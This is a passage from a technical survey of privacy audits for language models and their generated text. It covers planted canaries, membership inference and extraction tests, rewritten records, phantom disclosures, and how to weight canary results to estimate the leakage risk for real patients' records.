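where V is the number of different words in the generated text. Adding 1 keeps the probability of an unseen pair above zero. The attacker multiplies these probabilities along the canary, then divides the result by the canary's average score on text from four reference models, two trained with the canary and two without. This corrects for canaries made of common word pairs. Two other attacks look for generated texts that share many words with the canary or have a similar meaning.

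With 12 copies of each planted canary, the attacks had the following AUCs:

| Canaries | Attack on the model | Word pairs | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real film reviews | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Unusual machine-written reviews | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Real news articles | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Unusual machine-written news | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

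The paper's introduction gives 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news, slightly below the best results in the table.

Meeus and colleagues then varied the number of copies. The attack on generated text needed 16 copies of a canary to do about as well as the attack on the model did with two, or about eight times as many. At low false positive rates, the factor was closer to 16. A better attack on the generated text would reduce these factors. The attacker already knew the training procedure, the prompts, the sampling settings and all the training data except which canaries it included. That is reasonable for a worst-case audit, but few real attackers would know so much.

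The attack on the model kept improving as the canaries became stranger, even when they were random tokens, while the attack on the generated text improved at first and then fell almost to chance. A hospital that planted only random tokens could therefore conclude that the generated letters it published leak nothing, even if they reveal which ordinary letters were in the training data. An audit of the model also cannot reliably identify the records most exposed in the generated text, because the two attacks' scores for individual canaries had a correlation of only about 0.2.

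### An ordinary beginning and an unusual ending

To make a canary memorable and likely to influence the generated text, Meeus and colleagues kept the first 10, 20 or 30 words of a real record and had a language model write an unusual ending. The model being tested is likely to start a text in a similar way, and may then continue with something from the ending. All the canaries in this test were about equally surprising overall, and each one used in training was planted 16 times.

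On film reviews, the AUC was 0.67 for fully machine-written canaries, 0.76 for mixed canaries that began with 30 real words, and 0.74 for entirely real text. On news, the best mixed canaries reached 0.72, compared with 0.69 for machine-written and 0.68 for real ones. With about 500 canaries in each set, differences of 0.02 can easily arise by chance, so only the rise from 0.67 to 0.76 is clear evidence for the mixed design. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack detected at most 6.9% of the mixed canaries on either dataset, compared with 10.1% of the real film reviews and 8.9% of the machine-written news.

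The design has a drawback for the hospital, because a real letter usually begins with a real patient's name. The hospital could use the beginnings of its invented letters instead.

Very little of a canary's wording reached the generated text. A 50-word canary contains 49 pairs of neighbouring words. On average, 29.6 of these appeared somewhere in the generated film reviews if the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 if it was not. Eight-word sequences from a canary almost never appeared in either case. The canary the attack detected most confidently was a film review followed by a repeated photo credit, "Embed from Getty Images". The credit appeared in the generated text, but the longest match covered only 52 of the canary's 296 characters.

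The attack can therefore reveal that someone's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if, for example, all the records come from an HIV clinic. It does not recover the record, which the attacker must already have. The attack also became stronger when the model generated more text, so an audit of a small sample may understate the risk of a larger release.

### Training a second model on the generated text

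The audit by Mitchell and colleagues replaces the word counts with a language model. The steps are:

1. Fine-tune Gemma 3 on the Enron emails and the planted canaries, as in their audit of the model itself.
2. Have this model write 100,000 emails in response to the prompt used in training, without excluding unlikely tokens.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original Gemma 3 on the generated emails, going through them five times.
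4. Run the same membership inference test on this second model as on the first, with the same planted and held-out canaries.

A planted email about a late propane delivery might make the first model write slightly more often about railways or fuel shortages. Word pairs reveal this shift only if the same pairs recur, but the second model can also learn which subjects and phrasings tend to occur together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a link to "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's preferences by training on its output about unrelated subjects.

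Anyone repeating the audit should be careful with the published pseudocode. It lists the planted canaries among the inputs for training the second model, which would give the attacker the answers. The text mentions only the generated emails, and the reported number of training steps matches five passes over those emails alone.

The table shows the share of planted canaries that each attack detected at a false positive rate of 1%. Random guessing would detect 1% of them.

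| Canaries | Word pairs, 10 copies | Second model, 10 copies | Second model, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 1.4% | 12.3% | Not tested |
| Real beginning, machine-written ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
| Machine-written, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Machine-written, temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | Not tested |

The second model detected far more canaries, but the comparison puts the word-pair attack at a disadvantage. Mitchell and colleagues ran the word-pair attack without the reference models that Meeus and colleagues had used, because they wanted to audit a single release. They expect that reference models would strengthen both attacks. Their main comparison also uses the second model's highest score from any point in its training, which slightly favours that model.

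The best type of canary depends on the attack. Canaries with real beginnings did best against the attack that used word pairs, and those sampled at a temperature of 2 did best against the attack that used the second model. An email sampled at that temperature may begin normally and end strangely, as in the mixed design, but it uses no private text. Canaries made of random tokens again did badly.

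The second model could also predict the last ten tokens of some planted canaries from their first 50 tokens, most successfully for canaries generated at a temperature of 0.8. This is more serious than membership inference because an attacker can recover part of a training record from the published text alone.

With three copies instead of ten, the attack detected less than 3% of the canaries. Mitchell and colleagues also found that keeping the model private gave considerable protection even at ten copies. But they always generated 100,000 emails, so their results don't show how much protection would remain if the hospital published a million letters. Training the second model took about as much computing as fine-tuning the first, so it would be practical for the hospital to run the audit on the exact letters it plans to release.

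### Rewritten records and an invented drug

A model can rewrite each private record instead of writing new records from scratch. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (October 2026), Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the rewritten records and attacked that model. They intended to release the model, not the rewritten records, but their test resembles the one by Mitchell and colleagues because both look for traces of the originals in a model trained only on generated text.

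They started with 5,000 patient records from Synthea and added 100 canaries. Each canary combined details from one of those records with a new identity and a made-up drug, such as "Mabsartinib", at the end of the medication list. They planted 20 canaries once each, and further groups of 20 with 4, 16, 32 and 64 copies. After fine-tuning, they gave the model the original record up to the drug and ranked the right name among 6,300 unused invented ones, so the maximum exposure was 12.62 bits. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B, the smaller of two models they tested:

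| Training method | Mean exposure, in bits | Canaries ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% |
| Original records | 12.22 | 86% |
| Records with identifiers removed | 12.16 | 87% |
| Original records, differential privacy at ε = 8 | 1.74 | 0% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% |
| Rewritten by GPT-5.5, told to replace rare details | 2.21 | 5% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3.5-4B, told to replace rare details | 6.94 | 24% |

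Canaries filled 2,340 of the 7,340 training records (32%), and these records trained the model to end the list with an invented drug. The 20 canaries with 64 copies each made up 17% of all records. In earlier fine-tuning tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, canaries with few copies had much higher exposure when other canaries in the same run had many. After fine-tuning on the original records, Qwen3.5-4B had a 16% chance of producing a drug that appeared in only one of them. This probably overestimates the risk for a real secret that occurs once among ordinary records.

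The exposure scores partly correct for this, because a model that has learned to write invented drug names should also assign higher probabilities to the 6,300 unused ones. The 16% has no such correction, because Zhao and colleagues held out no complete canary records and compared such probabilities only with those of the original model. Some of the increase may therefore come from learning the format.

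The large share of canaries matters less for comparing methods, since they all started from the same mixture. But it makes it harder to judge how much each method reduces a model's usefulness. Differential privacy generally reduces usefulness more when there is less data, and this test had only 5,000 ordinary records, so the reduction may look larger than it would be for a large hospital. Synthea can produce as many patients as a tester needs, and with about 232,000 ordinary records, the same canaries would make up only 1% of the training data.

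The choice of secret also favours some methods. The rewriting model was instructed to replace details rare or distinctive enough to identify a patient, and a drug found in no other patient's record clearly fits that description. The tool that removed identifiers looks for names and addresses, so it left the drug in place. Using a common diagnosis as the secret might have reversed this ranking, since the model was also instructed to leave common clinical information unchanged. In one example, GPT-5.5 changed a patient's name, age and address but kept most of her nearly 30 conditions. A relative might recognise her from such a combination, and the test would not detect this risk.

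Rewriting can also fail on a single copy. The model rewrote each copy separately, and if it overlooked the drug 1% of the time, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of 64 rewrites still contained it. Averages can hide such failures. Among the 20 canaries with 16 copies, Qwen3.5-4B had a 0.5% chance of producing one of the drugs, even though the rewriter was instructed to replace it. For the next most exposed of the 20, the chance was one in 100 billion.

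Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to compare rewrites by various GPT models with the original records and rate how private the rewrites were. Its ratings ranked the sets of rewrites in nearly the same order as the measured leakage, with a correlation of 0.89. A hospital could use such ratings as a quick check before release, but they have been shown to be accurate only for the kind of secret in this test.

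### True and phantom disclosures

Researchers can also test a release using real records instead of planted secrets. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) randomly assign each person's data to a training set or a holdout set, and use only the training set to generate text. They then list details that occur in only one person's records, such as a phone number, and count how many from each set appear in the generated text.

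If generated text matches a record in the holdout set, the match can't result from training on that record. It may be a lucky guess, or the original model may have been trained on a web page that contained the number. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantom disclosures. In one test, they fine-tuned a small Gemma 3 model on half of a collection of invented financial documents and used it to generate 100,000 texts. A detector for personal data found 763 unique items from the collection in the output, 492 from the training half and 271 from the holdout half.

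They conclude that phantoms make up over 35% of the matches, the share found in the holdout half. But the halves were split at random, so about 271 of the training half's 492 matches would probably have appeared anyway. Phantoms would then make up about 71% of all matches. Training on the documents would account for about 221 of the 492, and nothing identifies which ones.

The same counts give a lower bound on ε. If the generator had learned nothing from its training records, about half the matches would come from each set. The training half's share was 64.5%, or at least 59.0% after allowing for chance, so ε is at least ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36. The allowance counts each document as one coin toss, however many matching items it contains, because all its items were assigned to the same half together. Amin and colleagues also tested sequences of 11 to 20 words, but some of those results can't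 be right. For the financial documents, they report a lower bound of 83% on a share that is 58% by their own counts.

A generator trained with differential privacy at ε = 10 produced only 26 personal items, 15 from the training half and 11 from the holdout half, which is consistent with chance. Rewriting gave less protection in some cases. When Gemini 3 Flash was told to rewrite job advertisements without personal data or exact sentences, 121 personal items still appeared in the results, 116 of them from the training half.

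For membership inference, they also measured how close in meaning each unusual record was to its nearest generated text. On rewritten newspaper comments, this attack had an AUC of 0.93, while the word-pair attack on canaries had 0.51. The two attacks had different targets, so the gap doesn't show which would do better on the same records. In another test, on text from a fine-tuned model, the canary attack reached 0.56 while their own membership attacks were no better than chance.

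The method needs no planted records or reference models, and it finds actual items that someone can inspect. A phantom phone number may still belong to a real person, so the hospital might want to remove it anyway. But the test covers only the kinds of details the tester searches for, and a personal-data detector misses some of those. Unlike someone who plants canaries, the tester also can't choose how rare the secrets are or how often they are repeated.

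### Choosing a test for a release

Haney, Pujol and Ted point out in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics* that, besides typical and worst-case canaries, testers can plant records from a minority to measure that group's risk. Testers who can't plant records must instead compare existing training and holdout records, so they can't design worst-case canaries and have fewer choices for small groups. In this setting, Haney and colleagues succeeded mainly with attacks that exploited a peculiarity of the generator.

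They also attacked generators that common open-source privacy metrics had rated as safe, and succeeded with every combination of dataset and generator they tried. No single attack worked best in every case, so an attack's low score may only mean that it didn't suit the generator.

The hospital can combine the two approaches in one training run. It could hold out a random tenth of its real patients and half of its invented ones, since the statistical test by Amin and colleagues doesn't require equal halves. It would then search the generated letters for real patients' details, count word pairs, and train a second model on the letters. The invented patients should include some with ordinary letters and some whose letters begin normally and end strangely, each with its own held-out group. If the hospital later decides to release the model too, it will need to attack the model directly, because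 canaries that left no trace in the generated letters may still be easy to extract.

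## When results on planted secrets apply to real records

Suppose the hospital's attack recovers 31% of the insurance numbers it planted. The managers deciding whether to release the model want a figure for their real patients, and the 31% is the only one they have. Giving them that figure treats recall on canaries as recall on natural records. The hospital can get the arithmetic in this step right by using counts from its own letters, but the step also relies on an assumption about how models memorize, which needs evidence.

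### A weighted sum and its assumption

The hospital first sorts its real secrets into groups whose members should be about equally easy to recover, for example by the number of letters in which an insurance number occurs. If the groups hold shares w₁, w₂ and so on of the real secrets, and the attack recovers shares r₁, r₂ and so on of each group, then

recall on real secrets = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + …

The hospital can count the shares w. It doesn't know the rates r, so it substitutes the recall it measured on canaries designed for each group (c₁, c₂ and so on). This assumes that planted and natural secrets in the same group leak at the same rate.

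In the hospital's test, half the canaries occurred once, and the attack recovered 2% of them. The other half occurred ten times, and it recovered 60%. The plain average is 31%. But in the real letters, 95% of the insurance numbers occur once and 5% occur ten times, so the estimate for real patients is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%.

The 31% would be right only for a hospital where half the patients have ten letters.

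A mismatch can also make the risk look too small. If the hospital had planted every number once, it would have reported 2% instead of 4.9%, because the small group of frequent patients accounts for 3 of the 4.9 points. With the same test, a dialysis clinic where 60% of patients have ten letters would report 2% when the true figure is 36.8%.

The result also depends on whether the shares are of insurance numbers or of mentions. The 4.9% is a share of insurance numbers, each belonging to one patient. A program that counts every mention in the letters counts a patient with ten letters ten times. The shares then become about 66% and 34%, and the sum becomes 22%. Both results are correct, but only the 4.9% measures how many patients are at risk.

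An error in one group's recall affects total recall in proportion to the group's size. If real patients with one letter leaked at 10% instead of 2%, the true recall would be 12.5%. The same eight-point error among patients with ten letters would change the total by only 0.4 points, so the hospital should put most of its effort into the larger group. With 100 canaries in each group, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.7 points, nearly all of it from the canaries planted once. Planting about 168 of the 200 canaries once would reduce the margin to about 2.2 points.

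### How a simulation goes wrong

A mismatch between how often canaries and real numbers are repeated is the easiest failure to repair. If the hospital planted canaries at every repetition count that occurs in its letters, it can reweight the results to match the real shares without training another model. But if 1% of the real numbers occur fifty times and no canary did, the test can't measure that group, which could add up to one percentage point to the total.

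The other failures affect the measured recall itself, and one of them is planting the wrong kind of secret. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider codes like theirs reasonable stand-ins for social security numbers, but they call it a bigger leap to assume that models memorize abstract facts about a person in the same way. A recall of 4.9% on insurance numbers is therefore weak evidence of what the recall on diagnoses would be.

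Even real text can be planted in an unrealistic context. Mitchell and colleagues planted real Enron emails from outside the training set, but every planted email had the same placeholder subject line. They also accepted an email only if its first 60 tokens differed by at least ten edits from every other passage of that length in the collection. This rule keeps the planted and held-out sets distinct, but it excludes much of the forwarded, quoted and mass-mailed text, which appears in several near-copies and is probably easier for a model to memorize.

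A different error arises when real values are easier to guess than planted ones. For example, 30% of real patients might have high blood pressure, while the hospital draws its planted diagnoses evenly from 50 conditions. If the model has memorized one diagnosis in ten in both groups, and the attacker guesses high blood pressure for the rest, the attack is right for 37% of real patients but only 11.8% of planted ones. Subtracting the success rates on held-out records, 30% and 2%, still leaves different lifts of 7 points for real patients and 9.8 for planted ones.

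Canaries can also change the model under test. Mitchell and colleagues trained a separate model for each type of canary. Their strangest canaries, sampled at a temperature of 2 or more, increased the model's loss on ordinary emails when repeated many times. The researchers also measured how closely each model's emails matched real ones. Planting real emails did the least damage, machine-written canaries did more, and random tokens did more still.

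Canaries may also affect one another, as Schwarzschild and colleagues found in fine-tuning. The hospital's 2% for numbers planted once may be partly due to the numbers planted ten times in the same run. If a run with only single copies gave 0.5%, the estimate for real patients would fall from 4.9% to 3.5%.

Finally, most tests give the attacker the exact words before the secret, or at least the secret's format. If recall is 60% for an attacker who has the heading of a letter and 5% for one who knows only the patient's name, the 60% applies to people who would have the heading, such as a relative or an insurer. If one attacker in ten has the heading and the rest know only the name, average recall is 10.5%.

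### Numbers planted to make differences visible

Two papers on private training planted ID numbers in the same simple sentence. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, proposed adding noise only to the parts of training that involve sensitive tokens. They added "My ID is 341752" ten times to a collection of Wikipedia articles, "to make the differences between models more salient". For the same reason, Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Provably Confidential Language Modelling*, planted ten such numbers 20 times each in two collections of dialogues.

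Planting repeated copies of a secret number helps when comparing privacy methods. With a single copy, small models might rank the number no better than chance whether or not the developer had protected them, so the test could not distinguish the methods. With ten copies, Shi and colleagues measured exposures of up to 20 bits in the unprotected model, about the maximum for a six-digit number. Models trained with selective noise always had lower exposure at similar perplexity.

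Repeating the planted secret also helped to reveal a weakness in selective noise, which depends on a detector to mark the sensitive tokens. Shi and colleagues found that when the detector missed the planted number, exposure became high as training continued. Zhao and colleagues found that exposure under selective noise was similar to exposure without protection whenever the detector missed some secrets. This weakness is useful to know about even if no number in real records occurs 20 times.

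Neither result is an estimate of risk. In the customer-service dialogues that Shi and colleagues simulated, a customer's name appears once per conversation, so a number planted ten times doesn't represent a typical customer. A single canary also can't support fine distinctions in exposure. Half of all unmemorized numbers score above 1, so exposures of 0.2 and 1.2 are both consistent with no memorization, even though, as Shi and colleagues point out, the rank number is roughly twice as high at 0.2.

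Repeating canaries can even bias a comparison between methods. Zhao and colleagues' method first masks repeated sentences, which removes 19 of the 20 copies of each canary before training. The paper describes this step only as part of the new method, so the competing methods apparently trained on all 20. The step wouldn't remove a real account number that occurred in twenty different sentences. The new method's exposure was close to 0, but the test doesn't show how much of that came from removing the copies.

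The 0 is puzzling because the paper reports the highest exposure among the ten canaries. If a model had never seen any of the ten numbers, the highest exposure would typically be about 3.9, and all ten would fall below 1 in only about one test in a thousand. Measuring exposure for held-out numbers could help explain why the score is so low.

### Planted and natural secrets in one model

To test the assumption behind the weighted sum directly, researchers can run the same attack on planted and natural secrets in the same model and compare recall group by group. Very few studies come close to this. In October 2026, Schwarzschild and colleagues still listed which canaries best represent natural records as an open question, and said that their own results do not calibrate the risk to such records.

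Shi and colleagues attacked natural secrets as well as their planted number. They took 500 digit sequences from the Wikipedia articles, generated 500 others in a similar format, and tried to separate the two sets by the model's perplexity. Accuracy reached 90% on the unprotected model. Some of that accuracy may come from the choice of control set, since numbers in an encyclopedia are often years, which would tend to have low perplexity even in an article outside the training data. They measured the planted number by exposure instead, so the two results can't be compared directly.

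Wei and colleagues randomly assigned how often each invented biography and each real court case appeared in the Hubble models' training data. A difference in recall between the two therefore can't be explained by frequency, though it could be due to length or wording. Because the researchers planted both kinds of text, the comparison doesn't show how well the models recall people who were already in the web corpus.

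Mitchell and colleagues provide the most useful benchmark, although they planted the real emails too and used a separate model for each type of canary. In their audit of generated text, the detection rate for emails sampled at a temperature of 2 was almost three times the rate for real emails. The rate for random tokens was one-fifth of the real-email rate, while the rate for emails sampled at a temperature of 0.8 was much closer to it.

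For worst cases there is better evidence, since Aerni and colleagues matched mislabelled images to the most exposed natural photograph.

It is easier to check whether planted records resemble real ones than whether they leak as easily. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes a check of resemblance for models trained on DNA. The researchers added random sequences, called canaries, to several datasets, including bacterial and yeast DNA, and tested whether a data holder could find and remove them before training. The canaries were easy to identify by length, because they had 64 letters and the real sequences had 256. The other features they calculated did not separate the two. This suggests that a data holder would need to use length to filter out the canaries, but a short random sequence could still be easier or harder for a model to memorize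 than a long natural one.

Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, avoid planting secrets. Web pages and program code already contain many strings generated by a known random process, such as shortened links, Ethereum cryptocurrency addresses, and hashes (fixed-length fingerprints computed from files). They found 16,989 such strings in RefinedWeb, a large web corpus, and 293 in the 0.2% of the Pile set aside for validation and testing.

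Anyone can run the same random process again, so a tester can generate any number of new strings as controls. An Ethereum address has 160 bits, so a new one is practically certain not to match an existing one. The tester ranks the published string among, say, 999 new ones. A string that the model has not memorized has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. The tester would have to leave out strings that people chose themselves, such as short links made of words, because a random generator would hardly ever produce them.

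These natural identifiers avoid several of the failures above. They occur in their original context and at their original frequency, nobody can guess them, and the tester attacks the model as it is. But they are not personal data, and a model may memorize a hash in a software log differently from a phone number in an email signature.

They could also help test the assumption. A developer could plant new hashes in similar pages, at the same repetition counts as natural ones, and compare recall on the two sets. A large difference would cast doubt on planted secrets in general. Close agreement would support the assumption for hashes and make it somewhat more plausible for account numbers.

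### The case for using only private data

In *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, Ochs and Habernal (2026) argue that neither public nor simulated data can replace private data in a valid test. They study attacks on redacted text, which try to restore names and other personal details that were removed from a document.

Ochs and Habernal argue that earlier attacks looked successful because the attacker already had the answers. In one study, GPT-4 identified the people in five of seven redacted Swiss court rulings, but the researchers had supplied news articles that named them. In another, GPT-3 recognised 59% of celebrities from redacted biographies, but it had trained on their Wikipedia pages. Ochs and Habernal make the same objection to the reconstruction attack of Lukas and colleagues, whose model had trained on the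 original documents. The objection is fair when the conclusion is about redaction, but a test of memorization requires the model to train on the originals.

Published medical and legal texts usually have personal details removed, so they lack the answers needed to check an attack's guesses. If the answers are public, the attacking model may have trained on them. Researchers could check this with open models whose training data is known, but these are weaker at drawing inferences than the best commercial models.

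Simulated text avoids using real people's documents, but it can make an attack look either too weak or too strong. A real letter may contain details, such as a patient's job or dialect, that point to a town or an employer. If the simulated letter lacks these links, the attack fails and redaction looks safer than it is. The attack can look too strong if it recovers a name such as James Smith because the model that generates the letters and the attacking model both produce that name often. The text generator may also copy real people's details from its own training data. Generating the text with differential privacy limits this, but Ochs and Habernal consider the resulting text too incoherent to stand in for documents such as patient records.

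That leaves private documents that no language model has trained on. Companies and public institutions hold such documents but restrict who can see them and what researchers can publish. Ochs and Habernal asked their institution's ethics board for permission to use leaked data. The board refused because the people concerned had not consented, which would make the research illegal for a public institution. It also objected that a successful attack could expose people in documents already published. The board suggested synthetic data, which Ochs and Habernal consider inadequate. They conclude that public researchers currently can't study these attacks in a transparent and reproducible way.

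They still ran a small trial on documents that were unlikely to be in the attacking model's training data. They used 28 Czech court notices, translated into English, and transcripts of 41 travel videos that had fewer than 100 views each and were uploaded after the model's release. A program masked the personal details, and the model had three guesses for each. It exactly restored 5.5% of the masked items in the notices and 19.1% of those in the transcripts.

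Many of the model's successes had little to do with private information. In one court notice, the masking program had missed one mention of a name that it masked elsewhere. In a video about New York, it had left "I Love NY gift shop" in the text. Most of the personal names that the model restored from the videos belonged to public or religious figures, such as Buddha. When a court notice gave no clue to a name, the model guessed common Czech names.

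### Replies to the objection

The trial shows that real documents need a control too. The program that masked the text also supplied the list of right answers, so any detail it missed was not scored. The trial also had no comparison to separate luck, public knowledge and inference from context, so the 19.1% combines all three.

Canaries with new random secrets avoid much of the problem of prior knowledge. Comparing planted patients with held-out ones also corrects for shared habits, such as a preference for the name James Smith, because these help the attacker equally with both groups.

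Held-out records can't correct the opposite error, where the simulation lacks a pattern found in real records. If real letters link a patient's job to a diagnosis and the simulated letters don't, both the planted and the held-out letters lack the link. The test may then underestimate what an attacker could learn about real patients, and no one could tell this from its results.

The objection also matters less for refuting a privacy guarantee or comparing two defences, since neither requires the measured rates to match those for real records. Ochs and Habernal's argument is strongest against estimates of the risk to real people, because tests on simulated records alone can't show that real records leak in the same way.

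Natural identifiers address part of that argument because they are real, public and random, but they can only test memorization. Nobody can infer a missing hash from the surrounding text, so these identifiers can't be used to measure how much a redacted letter reveals.

The institution that holds the private data could give a more complete answer by checking the simulation against real records. The hospital already has its patients' letters, and its billing system lists their insurance numbers, so its staff could check whether an attack recovers the correct ones. They could try to recover the numbers of a random sample of patients from the trained model, use patients left out of training as a control, and publish only the recall for each group. They would need permission, but they would not have to give the letters to anyone else.

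Suppose they recover the numbers of 3.2% of real patients with one letter and 52% of those with ten, compared with 2% and 60% for the canaries. The weighted sum is then 5.6% for real patients, close to the 4.9% from the canaries. The totals agree partly by luck, because the canary rate is too low for patients with one letter and too high for those with ten. A check of only the total at the same hospital would have missed both errors.

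The check also needs many patients. If the leak rate were 4% for real patients with one letter and 2% for the canaries, the hospital would need about 1,100 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 of each, finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the two leak at similar rates.

Canaries are useful even to a hospital that can run attacks on real records. The hospital can randomly choose how many times each canary is repeated, and it can plant enough examples of cases that are rare among its patients. It can also give the invented letters and the code to outside researchers, who could repeat that part of the test on another model. The researchers would still have to trust the hospital's figures for real patients, so this only partly meets the demand for transparent research.

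Ochs and Habernal call for formal descriptions of what an attacker knows, who has access to the data and how the defence works. Researchers who run a canary test need to state the same things before anyone can judge whether the results apply to real records.

### What a justification must contain

The evidence a study needs depends on its claim. For example, the hospital trains one model on its original letters and another on letters from which a program has removed identifiers. It plants the same invented patients in both sets of letters before the program runs, and holds out an equal number of other invented patients. The results in the table are invented.

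| Claim | What the justification must show | What the hospital could report |
|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers reduces leakage | Training and attacks were otherwise the same; the program treats planted and real identifiers alike; the ranking holds across repetition counts and training runs | The program found 97% of planted and 96% of real insurance numbers in a hand-checked sample. The second model leaked less in all three pairs of runs, both at one copy and at ten. |
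| Training on the original letters can leak at least this much | The planted records are of a type the claim covers; the attack does better on them than on held-out records, after allowing for chance | The attack detected 70% of planted letters containing a wrong diagnosis, at a false positive rate of 1%. Such mistakes occur in real letters. Some real letters may be more exposed. |
| An attacker could recover about 5% of real patients' insurance numbers from the first model | The share of real secrets in each group; recall and its margin of error for each group; evidence that planted and real secrets leak alike; what the attacker knows; whether the canaries changed the model | 95% of numbers occur once and 5% ten times. The estimate is 4.9% from canaries and 5.6% from real patients. The attacker knows the patient's name and birth date. A run with only single copies gave nearly the same recall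 for them. |

The comparison doesn't require the planted numbers to appear exactly as often as real ones, so the hospital could repeat them to make a difference between the defences easier to detect. It would still have to check that the repetition doesn't favour one defence.

If the hospital can't attack real letters, it can still report the third result as a range. It might assume that real patients with one letter leak at between half and three times the canaries' rate, while those with ten letters leak at the same rate as the canaries. The estimate would then lie between about 4% and 8.7%. The hospital would have to explain why it chose those limits, because the canaries can't establish them.
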